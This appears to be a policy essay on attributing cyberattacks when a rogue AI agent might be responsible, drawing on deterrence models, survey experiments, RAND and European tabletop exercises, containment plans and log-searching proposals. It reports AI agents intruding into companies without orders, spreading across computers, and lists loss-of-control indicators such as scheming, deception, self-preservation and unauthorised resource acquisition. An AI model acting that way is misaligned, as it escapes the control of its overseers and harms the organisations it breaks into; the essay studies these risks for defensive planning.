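At first, Israel takes 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50%. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. An attack that looks Saudi must be Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

After the improvement in detection, Iran detects the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which then attacks whenever it can. The additional Saudi attacks lower the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. The chance of an attack in any round of the game rises from 43% to 67%.

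Iran no longer strikes anyone, which ends both deterrence and the risk of a mistaken strike. Monitoring that catches more AI intrusions without showing who is behind them could have the same two effects.

Seeking certainty about who is responsible can also lead to more attacks. Suppose the United States learns that some North Korean attacks contain a snippet of code that nobody else uses. It can now be sure who launched the attacks with the snippet, but an alarm without it looks more like a false one. In the example, the United States retaliates less often after those alarms, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25% to 33%. Provider logs might have a similar effect. Once governments expect logs to settle such cases, they may hesitate to act without them, and a guilty state could choose a model that leaves none.

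In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving the government a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. Giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the government is tempted to use it whenever it is unsure who attacked. An innocent suspect is then more likely to be struck by mistake, though the strike does less harm. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers, they advise governments to retaliate aggressively when they have the right information and to accept that they can't answer every attack.

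Allies may have to decide together whether to retaliate. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a four-member coalition that retaliates if at least two members vote for it. The coalition retaliates after 92% of real attacks, averaged over 13 assumptions about how well its members judge. A low threshold also leads to more mistaken retaliation. If each member independently votes correctly 80% of the time and two votes are enough, the coalition retaliates after 97% of real attacks and 18% of false ones. Requiring all four votes cuts these figures to 41% and 0.2%. But real allies often rely on the same intelligence, so they could all make the same mistake. Requiring more votes would then protect an innocent state much less.

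### An attacker that retaliation can't deter

The attackers in the model weigh what they gain against the risk of punishment. A rogue AI would have no reason to consider that risk, because retaliation would fall on somebody else. In the model, it would be like an attacker that takes every opportunity, and other attackers could hide their attacks among its own.

Suppose criminals carry out one serious intrusion a year that looks like the rival's work, and the government retaliates only when it is more than 80% sure the rival is responsible. The rival can carry out four intrusions a year without being punished, because it is then responsible for four out of five, or exactly 80%. If rogue AIs add three similar intrusions, the rival can carry out 16, which is 80% of 20. This example is much cruder than the full model, but it shows how a few rogue AI incidents could let a hostile state carry out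 many more intrusions without being punished.

The arithmetic assumes that the government knows about the rogue AIs. If it doesn't, it will attribute their three intrusions to the rival, in addition to the four the rival did carry out. The government will then think the rival is responsible for seven of the eight intrusions, or 88%, when the true figure is 50%. It will retaliate each time, and half its strikes will punish the rival for intrusions it did not carry out.

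Retaliating against a wrongly blamed state also won't stop the intrusions. Officials could conclude that the first strike was too weak and order a harder one, when they should instead become less sure of the rival's guilt. Suppose they were 80% sure, with a rogue AI as the only alternative. If a guilty rival had a 50% chance of continuing after the strike, and a rogue AI was certain to continue, further intrusions should lower their suspicion to about 67%, which would not have been enough to justify the first strike.

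Solar Sunrise shows that deterring states can conflict with catching other intruders. Baliga and colleagues argue that if confusion with independent hackers made the United States unwilling to answer real Iraqi attacks, it would do better not to detect those hackers at all. Retaliation against Iraq could not deter the teenagers, and ignoring them would make a real Iraqi attack easier to recognise. This makes sense if the only aim is to deter Iraq, but it would be bad advice for dealing with a rogue AI, which does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed.

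### Why cyber incidents have rarely escalated

Most of the evidence suggests that states respond mildly to cyberattacks. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness studied 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20 of them, generally at a low level. Baliga and colleagues cite an apparent exception from 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Hamas is not a state and Israel was already fighting it.

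Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, argue that cyber operations can help leaders out of a crisis by giving them an option short of military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes war games and a survey experiment that support this view. In the war games, players representing Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby through diplomats. In the survey experiment, 52% of 800 people recruited online chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% preferred the more escalatory offensive options.

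In games that Jacquelyn Schneider analysed at the US Naval War College, military officers were also cautious, hesitating to use cyber operations for fear of retaliation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a later game with 580 players. Learning that their own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability did not push players towards using nuclear weapons first. Players who had a way into the other side's system were more worrying, because overconfidence in that access encouraged them to attack the other side's nuclear forces. This suggests that being wrong and confident may be more dangerous than being unsure.

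Several survey experiments have tested what makes people hold back from retaliating. When Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks with the same effects but different means, Americans were less willing to retaliate for cyberattacks. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) varied the means, the damage, and the certainty and speed of attribution. Late and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation against both cyber and physical attacks, while the scale of the damage made no clear difference. If these findings are right, people hold back largely because they doubt who did it, and a president who claims to be certain could remove much of that restraint.

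The restraint also seems weakest towards the states most likely to attract false blame. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), an experiment with 2,025 Americans, found that respondents were less willing to retaliate when the attribution was less certain, but that they gave the benefit of the doubt more readily to allies than to rivals.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, report a less reassuring result. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, how to respond to an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either cyber or armed, and came from the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. A response counted as escalation if it answered a cyberattack with physical force, or punished a state for an attack by insurgents.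 After cyberattacks, 40.7% of the cadets escalated, compared with 5.0% after armed attacks.

Part of this gap comes from the list of responses, which gave cadets nothing more severe to choose after an armed attack by the Iranian army. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore compared the cadets' answers with the results expected from random choices. The figures below are for attacks by Iranian-sponsored insurgents.

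| Attack | Answers | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyber | Random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed | Cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed | Random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |

The cadets escalated more often than chance after the cyberattack and less often after the armed attack, so the list does not explain the whole gap. But their escalation was limited. When the Iranian army had attacked, 27% wanted to use physical force against Iran, compared with only 7% when the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran. This fits the idea that a milder response needs less certainty.

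The 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor faced the problem most like the one a rogue AI would pose. Of these cadets, 58% guessed that a state was behind the attack. Iran was the most common guess (44 cadets), followed by China (29) and Russia (20). Two details encouraged these guesses a little: the insurgents had crossed a border, and the survey had already asked about Iran. Even so, only 8% wanted to retaliate against the state they suspected, while 72% wanted to retaliate against the insurgents.

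Most of these cadets imagined a sponsor, but few wanted to attack it. This is good evidence that a wrong guess need not lead to retaliation against a state. But the cadets could punish the insurgents instead. After a rogue AI's attack there would be no insurgents, and officials who felt they had to strike someone might have only the suspected state as a target.

None of these people had to make a real decision. A cadet answering a survey doesn't face a frightened public or an enemy who may strike again that night. But a president has more to lose from a war than a survey respondent does, so may be more careful.

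### Whether a rogue AI's attacks would fit the record

The evidence on how states respond to cyberattacks comes mostly from times when the states involved were not close to war. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that no state had yet responded to a cyberattack with armed force. They argue that cyber operations can relieve pressure in ordinary times but may make matters worse in an acute crisis. They also warn that attacks on hospitals and winter power supplies have brought states closer to causing deaths and major destruction outside wartime.

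*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines one way this could happen between the United States and China. An attacker usually has to get into a network well before it can do damage, and a spy gets in using similar methods. A state that finds an intruder during a crisis may therefore mistake spying for preparation for an attack. In the blackout case, the AI agent's week inside the electricity company could look like preparation for the blackout, and an intruder in a second company could look like preparation for another blackout.

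The record also contains few attacks that killed anyone. Kreps and Das (2017), in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that American casualties sharply increased support for retaliation. This is hard to reconcile with Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that the scale of the damage hardly mattered, though people may react strongly to the first deaths and less to further ones. If patients died because a hospital lost power, a government could learn little from earlier cases in which hackers stole files.

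The restraint in the record comes partly from the attackers, because states choose their targets and often avoid damage that might provoke a war. A rogue AI would not weigh that risk, although it might also have no reason to cause harm. The agents that intruded without orders in 2026 mostly took data or tried to, so most rogue AI activity would probably resemble the intrusions that governments already tolerate. The danger is that, in rare cases, an agent could accidentally break something important and cause damage that a state would have taken care to avoid.

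An innocent state would also see the punishment as an unprovoked attack, whereas a guilty state that suffers a proportionate strike knows why and may decide to stop there. If the accuser has publicly announced the strike, the innocent state can be almost certain who attacked it, so uncertainty gives it no reason to wait. Its leaders may still decide that retaliating is too dangerous. Most past cases involve punished states that had actually done something, so they provide little evidence of how an innocent one would react.

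### What a denial is worth

An innocent state could try to prevent retaliation by convincing its accuser that it was not responsible. It would certainly deny the attack, but so would a guilty state, so the denial should hardly change a careful analyst's mind.

The public may be easier to sway. In a 2022 survey experiment, 954 Americans read that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two US oil tankers. Support for an air strike was 22% lower among those who read that Iran denied responsibility than among those who read that it admitted responsibility. A similar denial by Qatar, which has better relations with Washington, reduced support for escalation by about 1.5 times as much. When a later version added satellite images and other strong evidence against Iran, the effect of a denial shrank to less than a quarter. A rival falsely accused of causing the blackout would be believed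 less readily than a friendly state, but thin evidence against it would make its denial more believable.

To persuade the analysts, the accused state needs to do something that a guilty state would be much less likely to do, such as letting foreign investigators examine its hacking units' records. Suppose the accuser is 80% sure, and that half of innocent states would open their records but only 5% of guilty ones would. If the accused state opens its records, the accuser's suspicion should fall to about 29%. If it refuses, suspicion should rise to about 88%, even though an innocent state could have good reason to refuse, since the records could expose real operations and agents unrelated to the blackout.

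The problem is different if the AI did come from the accused state. "Our AI acted alone" may be true, but it is also a useful excuse. Imagine that an agent built by the rival's military has caused the blackout, and that the accuser thinks there is a 20% chance it escaped and an 80% chance somebody ordered the attack. Suppose states claim an escape 40% of the time when one happened and 10% of the time when they ordered the attack. The claim then raises the chance of a real escape to 50%. But if the excuse works, guilty states will use it more. Once they also use it 40% of the time, the claim leaves the chance at 20%.

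The excuse that an AI acted without orders will sound more plausible as governments hand more of their hacking to AI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, from the summer of 2026, warns that an agent sent to attack real targets could escape control and provoke a military confrontation. It describes a new American programme that lets private companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under government oversight, and notes that the programme's rules do not exclude AI agents. If one of those agents strayed into a Chinese power company during the blockade, Washington could truthfully say that nobody had ordered it to go there. But Beijing would know that the American government had approved the original operation, and would have little reason to believe that the intrusion was unintended.

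A copy of the agent might help settle the matter. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that defenders who capture an attacking agent could test how it responds to different situations. Investigators could test in the same way whether the agent breaks into power companies when its instructions don't mention them. This would work best on a copy they had captured themselves, because a guilty state could alter the agent or its instructions before handing it over. Even with a genuine copy, they would need the original orders to know what somebody had asked it to do.

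## How blaming a state changes the response and delays containment

A government that blames the wrong state can do a lot of harm even if it doesn't retaliate. It may prepare for a war that nobody planned and stop talking to a rival that has found the same intruder in its own networks. Meanwhile, the AI keeps taking over more computers. The most direct evidence of how officials would approach such a crisis comes from Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

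### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. The participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president through the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks in other countries, but nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. By then the agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

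Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise quickly to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agents spreading. They thought the United States could not both mobilise against China and work closely with it.

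The two may be more compatible than participants thought. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos, so some military readiness would make sense even against a rogue AI. But during a blockade, the rival could easily mistake that readiness for preparation to attack.

The order of responses also matters. A government that asks Beijing for help and then finds evidence of Chinese guilt can still mobilise, although it will have lost time and may have revealed what its investigators know. But if it mobilises first and then discovers a rogue AI, it has to ask for help from a state it has just threatened. Wright argues in NonZero that Americans tend to underestimate the domestic pressure on China's president, Xi Jinping, who may sometimes have to indulge nationalist feeling. Xi could therefore find it hard to help an accuser even if the same agent were inside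 Chinese power stations.

Participants said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. This is worrying because a spreading AI would probably cause more incidents, and each would add to the pressure to act against the suspected state.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution would shape the response. The question of who was responsible came up in every run, including one in which all 11 participants were current or former officials. The exercise is much weaker evidence that officials would blame China, because RAND does not report how many participants suspected China or whether any group recommended mobilising. Participants also had an unusually strong reason to consider a rogue AI, because they had come to an exercise about advanced AI.

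After a week, the script revealed that the AI was responsible, whatever the participants had decided. The exercise therefore can't show whether officials preparing for war would have taken longer to find the AI, or never found it. Participants also didn't have to act on their views, which a notetaker simply recorded. In a real crisis, a president might have accused China on television and sent ships towards Taiwan by the end of the week, and would find it much harder to change course.

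Four runs is also a very small sample, and the designers changed the scenario slightly between them. RAND's later exercise about an AI-generated virus, by comparison, had ten runs and 119 participants. Future runs of Robot Insurgency may give participants a way to attribute the attack quickly, which would better test how much attribution helps.

Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises related exercises in which AI companies rehearse for the aftermath of a catastrophe. He objects that such scenarios treat disaster as inevitable, assume that the public will panic, and are then taken as evidence of the threat. The last objection is a useful caution about RAND's exercise too. Its designers chose to emphasise loss of control, so their agents' overrunning the world within a week is not evidence of how likely this is.

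### What a week of delay could cost

Suppose the agent in the blockade case controls 10 computers when the blackout begins, and the number doubles every two days. After *t* days it controls 10 × 2^(*t*/2) computers, so after a week it has about 11 times as many as it started with. The table compares this with slower growth and no growth. The growth rates are invented, but the last two delays are the actual times it took to clear Iraq of Solar Sunrise and North Korea of Olympic Destroyer.

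| Delay | Doubles every two days | Doubles every week | Does not spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 days | 113 | 20 | 10 |
| 14 days | 1,280 | 40 | 10 |
| 22 days (Solar Sunrise) | 20,480 | 88 | 10 |
| 27 days (Olympic Destroyer) | About 116,000 | 145 | 10 |

Delay can also make the agent impossible to contain with the people available. An agent that doubles the number of computers it controls every two days grows by about 41% a day. If responders can clean 40 computers a day, they can deal with the original 10 in an afternoon. After about six and a half days, the agent is adding computers faster than they can clean them, and after a week it is adding about 47 a day. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

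The model becomes unrealistic over long periods. In the 83 days before OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in, 10 computers would have become about 31 trillion, far more than exist. A real agent would run out of easy targets or stolen accounts long before that. It might also have no reason to spread. The Medicare agent was looking for data, and there is no known sign that it used those 83 days to take over more computers.

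Victims can also shut an agent out without knowing whose it is. Hugging Face did this, although it didn't stop the agents inside OpenAI. If every victim shut the agent out quickly enough, blaming the wrong culprit would do little to help it spread.

Blaming a state causes only the part of the delay that an open-minded investigation would have avoided. If a government that blames the rival finds the AI on day 20, but would have found it on day 15 with an open mind, the mistake added five days. Blaming a state could even lead to the AI being found sooner. An electricity company that suspects petty thieves may call in a contractor, whereas a government that suspects a foreign attack will send its best investigators, who may notice that the intruder is an AI. Dismissing the intrusion as minor fraud may therefore be the worst mistake for containment. But once a government has publicly accused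 the rival, its investigators will have less freedom to look for anyone else.

### Responses that work whoever is guilty

RAND's participants looked for what they called "no-regret" options, actions that would make sense whoever had attacked. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Participants in one run added secure communications, because a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Participants in every run wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care.

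They doubted that the United States could do all of this. They did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable and questioned whether the government could shut down dangerous systems selectively instead of all at once. Private companies own most of the information the government would need. Some of the robots may also have come from abroad, so shutting them down could require help from foreign manufacturers. If those manufacturers were in the accused state, the accusation could make their help harder to get, weakening even a response that works against any attacker.

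Some of these "no-regret" measures could also do harm. Disconnecting a data centre can interrupt hospitals and banks. During a standoff, the rival might interpret the hardening of military networks as preparation for a strike. Telling the rival beforehand would reduce that danger, but officials who believed it was behind the attack would be reluctant to do so.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, offers a more detailed plan for matching the response to the danger. The first step is containment, which means denying the AI the things it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The plan has three classes of containment:

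- **Class 0** covers local measures, up to isolating a single data centre.
- **Class 1** covers wider restrictions on computing and networks, such as shutting down whole cloud regions.
- **Class 2** covers emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure, including power, and could itself harm billions of people.

As a rule of thumb, a government should use a type of containment only when the damage from the incident is at least about as large as the damage the containment would cause. Isolating the electricity company's infected computers would easily pass this test. Cutting off the country's cloud computing to stop one blackout would not, unless there was evidence that the agent was spreading.

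Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, in which control fails because of the way systems interact. For accidental incidents he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading during a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They are the clearest example of a response that doesn't depend on knowing who is responsible. A circuit breaker at a cloud company could suspend an account that suddenly rented thousands of computers, whether a Chinese officer or an escaped AI agent was using it.

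Adversarial incidents call for increasingly severe measures, each requiring higher-level approval than the last. Here the government does need some idea of what it is facing. Gruetzemacher's plan doesn't cover detection and verification, and he says the response should still work when both are poor. That is realistic for Class 0, but he also says Class 2 measures require extremely high confidence. In a crisis with a nuclear rival, officials might reach that confidence only after a long investigation, or might be just as confident, wrongly, that the rival is responsible.

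### Responses that need the right culprit

Containment keeps an AI from doing more damage but doesn't remove it. Gruetzemacher calls the next step threat neutralisation, and warns that lifting containment too early means starting over. A government that blamed the rival would easily make this mistake. If the two sides reached a truce, the government might reconnect the electricity company's systems, thinking the danger had passed. But the AI would still be running on other computers and could return using the same stolen passwords.

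| Response | If the rival did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate infected computers and replace passwords | Removes the rival's access | Removes the agent from those computers |
| Search AI developers' logs | May show who gave the orders | May show that nobody did, and which model to stop |
| Stop the model | The rival can switch to another | Ends the attack unless copies are running elsewhere |
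| Ask the rival for help | Gives it time and information | May lead to the agent's servers on its territory |
| Retaliate | May deter more attacks | Has no effect on the agent |

Stopping the model depends on finding its developer and getting honest information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard this could be even without a foreign suspect. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, between 15 and 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, and in the second turn they gained access to an equally capable model that anyone could download. The scenario involved deliberate misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials faced several of the same problems. They could not reliably assess the model themselves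 and depended on what its developer chose to share.

The fictional government had also publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. If such a company's model escaped during a confrontation, the government would have a strong political reason to prefer a foreign culprit. The exercise did not test this, but it did show participants how much a government could lose by acting against a national champion. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use funding and public contracts to get more information from developers, and this would be easiest to arrange before a crisis.

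Participants disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. There is a good case for widely sharing intelligence about a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher notes that no country could manage a major cross-border incident without either getting foreign cooperation or violating another state's sovereignty. If American officials remotely disabled the agent's servers in China without asking, Beijing could reasonably see this as a cyberattack, and the attempt to contain the AI could start a conflict.

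In every run of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before a crisis. The US and China later agreed, during Xi's state visit in September 2026, to create a channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as planned, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

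A working channel would let one side ask whether the other had found the same intruder, without first deciding who was guilty. But the answer, like a denial, would be hard to believe unless the side that asked, or an institution both trusted, could check it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see scope for cooperation on shared cybersecurity weaknesses but regard mistrust as an obstacle.

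### Recognising an AI emergency

Officials can lose time even if they don't blame anyone. In the European exercises, participants had no agreed thresholds for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, try to give officials something to watch for. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, they adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to warn of missile launches and military build-ups. They distinguish an "indicator", a behaviour to look out for, from an "indication", evidence that it is happening. They propose seven indicators:

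- **Scheming:** secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or other resources beyond what the system is allowed.
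- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that its designers did not intend, often in a situation unlike its training.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less safe or reliable after release.

Most of these indicators are easier for a developer to see than for a victim. The electricity company can't tell whether the intruder schemed against its developer or drifted from its training. It could see signs of unauthorised resource acquisition, such as strange network connections or stolen data, but a Chinese or Russian hacker would leave similar traces. The indicators are therefore more useful for judging how seriously to take rogue AI in general than for deciding who caused one blackout. That general judgment still affects the starting probability an analyst gives to a rogue AI being responsible.

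Tkeshelashvili and colleagues combine the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, people can no longer correct or contain the system, and the harm is large. The think tank published the scale in February 2026 and took no position on which level applied at that time.

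The Hugging Face break-in five months later exposed a weakness in the scale. The agents came from a controlled test, which would suggest Level 1, but they broke into a real company, which fits Level 4's description of measurable harm. Two officials could read the same definitions and disagree about whether to sound an alarm.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may also come too late. By Level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and at the most serious levels they may act too quickly for people to intervene. A government could respond sooner by tying low-effort actions to an early level. At Level 2, for example, it could automatically ask AI developers to search their logs after any unexplained attack on a power company.

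## Proposals for shared, independent and joint attribution

Even if a developer finds that its escaped agent caused a blackout, the affected country's government still has to persuade its public, its allies and the rival state. Some proposals would bring in evidence that one government can't get alone, and others would have a body more widely trusted than that government examine the evidence.

### Investigators without a government

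*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), written for RAND, sets out a detailed plan for a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium". It would have 20 to 40 expert members from technology companies, universities and research organisations, possibly including CrowdStrike from the United States, Kaspersky from Russia and Huawei from China. Teams of often fewer than ten would do the technical work. Governments could volunteer information but not join. Davis and colleagues argue that governments accuse each other for political reasons, keep their evidence secret and would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hackers.

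Only a victim could request an investigation, and the victim would have to open its network to the investigators. Votes from a minority of members would be enough to take the case, as four of the nine justices' votes are on the US Supreme Court. Members would analyse the evidence separately before looking for a consensus, and those who disagreed could record a minority opinion. The Consortium would let the parties concerned respond and would publish its findings, but it would leave any punishment to others.

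Separate analysis would help in investigating the blackout, because investigators who had not seen each other's conclusions would be less likely to settle on the same wrong suspect. A minority opinion could also keep the rogue AI explanation under consideration after most members had dismissed it. But during a blockade, the government would probably forbid the electricity company from showing its files to anyone from the rival state.

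Microsoft, which paid for the RAND study, had proposed its own attribution body in 2016. Unlike RAND's, it gave governments a role. Microsoft later called for a non-governmental body, according to a reader's comment on Internet Governance Project's *A Global Cyber-Attribution Organization* (2017). RAND's Consortium remains a proposal. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr cautions that a central institution would take significant time to set up, and points out that companies and other private investigators already often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do.

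In the RAND plan, Davis and colleagues suggest that technology companies such as Microsoft and Intel could fund the Consortium. They did not foresee that a rogue AI could give such funders a conflict of interest. Microsoft is now a major investor in OpenAI, whose models have broken into other companies' computers without orders. The plan excludes governments because they would protect their own operations, and that argument applies equally to AI developers and their investors. Excluding them too would deprive the Consortium of much of its expertise.

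### Joint statements by allies

In practice, Western governments have made joint accusations instead. Eichensehr dates this more coordinated approach to 2017. In March 2021, Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for a wave of break-ins through its Exchange email software. The United States, Britain, the European Union, NATO and others followed with coordinated statements four and a half months later.

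The statements made different accusations. The United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, while the EU said only that the activity came from Chinese territory. China denied the charge and accused the United States of hacking on a larger scale. The differences in wording are useful because they show how far each ally was willing to go in linking the activity to a sponsor.

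A joint attribution signed by many countries can make the evidence look stronger than it is, since many allies depend on the same American intelligence. Allies contribute more evidence when the intruder has also attacked targets in their own countries. If ten countries shared their findings after a blackout, they might learn that the intruder had also attacked allies of the suspected rival, which no single victim could have seen.

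### What joint investigations have achieved

Davis and colleagues draw lessons from the international investigations into the sinking of a South Korean warship and the shooting down of an airliner over Ukraine. The table also covers two inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria and shows how long each of the four took to name a state.

| Attack | Who investigated | Time to name a state | Response |
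|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, March 2010 | 50 South Korean and 24 foreign experts | 55 days | North Korea denied it and asked to send its own inspectors; Seoul refused |
| Shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over Ukraine, July 2014 | More than 100 people from five countries | 3 years 10 months | Russia denied it and vetoed a UN tribunal |
| Sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, Syria, April 2017 | Joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate | Nearly 7 months | Syria denied it; Russia vetoed the team's renewal |
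| Chlorine attack on Douma, Syria, April 2018 | About ten investigators at the chemical weapons inspectorate | 4 years 9 months | Syria denied it and refused to deal with the team |

The MH17 team brought together police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. They had the wreckage, intercepted telephone calls, and local people's photographs of a missile launcher on the road. In 2016 they announced that the launcher had come from Russia, and in 2018 that it belonged to a particular Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in November 2022. The team suspended its work the following February because it had no leads left to pursue without Russian cooperation.

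Davis and colleagues think that publishing the technical evidence produced general agreement on the *Cheonan* and MH17 findings despite the denials. That is broadly true of Western governments, but China never endorsed the *Cheonan* finding. The investigations worked mainly by persuading countries other than the accused and states friendly to it. In the blockade dispute, the accused would be a nuclear power deciding how to respond to punishment, so its opinion would matter most.

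The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that employs the inspectors, could have sarin from Khan Shaykhun compared with ingredients from the Syrian government's own supply, because Syria had surrendered its declared chemical stocks after joining the treaty in 2013. Laboratories found that the impurities matched. Investigators of AI lack this advantage because nobody keeps a similar collection of AI models for them.

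### Searching developers' logs

Two companies made the quickest successful attribution of a rogue AI in July 2026 by comparing their evidence. A government could make such comparisons routine by sending every large developer a list of traces from a victim's network, such as times, internet addresses, file names and unusual commands. Each developer would search its own logs and report any match. This would spare the victim from opening its whole network and the developers from handing over their customers' conversations.

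A match could resolve the case within hours, but the value of finding none depends on how many developers take part. Suppose analysts give a 25% chance that a rogue AI caused the blackout. If the participating companies run 60% of the models capable of it, and each would find its own agent 80% of the time, there is a 48% chance of a match if a rogue AI did it. If nobody reports one, the probability of a rogue AI falls to about 15%. If the companies run only 10% of the capable models, because the rest are in the rival state or are free to download, it falls only to about 23%, and an official would be seriously mistaken to treat the lack of a match as proof that no AI had escaped.

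Outsiders also need a reason to believe the logs. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logging for any AI agents that private companies use to hack criminals for the American government. The developer could, for example, deposit a hash of each day's logs with a neutral party that night. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the logs, so investigators could later check that the logs had not changed since the deposit. They still couldn't tell whether somebody had given an order outside the logged system.

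### Signatures and samples

In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that links to information about the system. Investigators could then start from the agent's identifier instead of guessing which developer to ask. The identifier is more reliable if the agent signs its requests with a secret key, because a website can then check the signature against the matching public key. OpenAI introduced signing for its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025.

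Unlike the letters "oai" in the RubyGems packages, a valid signature can come only from someone with the key. But an agent that escapes may leave the signing software behind, and probably would if it moved to another company's computers. Someone who stole a key could also frame its owner. Identifiers therefore work best for agents that stray while still running on their developer's systems. Investigators can infer little from an intruder's lack of a signature unless nearly all legitimate agents sign.

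Governments could also build a collection of records on how AI models hack, equivalent to the OPCW's samples. American and British government institutes already test leading models, and they could record the tools each one uses most, the mistakes it repeats and how it writes notes. Investigators could then compare an intruder's behaviour with these records. Outside researchers traced the RubyGems packages in a similar way, but the institutes would start before an attack and cover more than one developer.

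A match would identify the model but not who ran it. Identifying a batch of sarin is more informative because the Syrian government controlled its own stocks, whereas thousands of people can run a freely downloadable Chinese model. A laboratory that announced "the intruder is a Chinese model" during a blockade might do more harm than good, even if it was right.

### Reporting deadlines

New laws require large AI developers to report serious incidents to state authorities within a set time of learning about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, generally allows 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The state authorities would then have to pass the news to the victim.

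Such deadlines could have given Australia earlier notice of the break-in at its Medicare portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August 2026, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australians on 10 September. A 72-hour rule would have required notice by 15 August, and a 15-day rule by 27 August. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before that record. The laws might not have applied here, because California's definition of a reportable loss of control requires death or injury.

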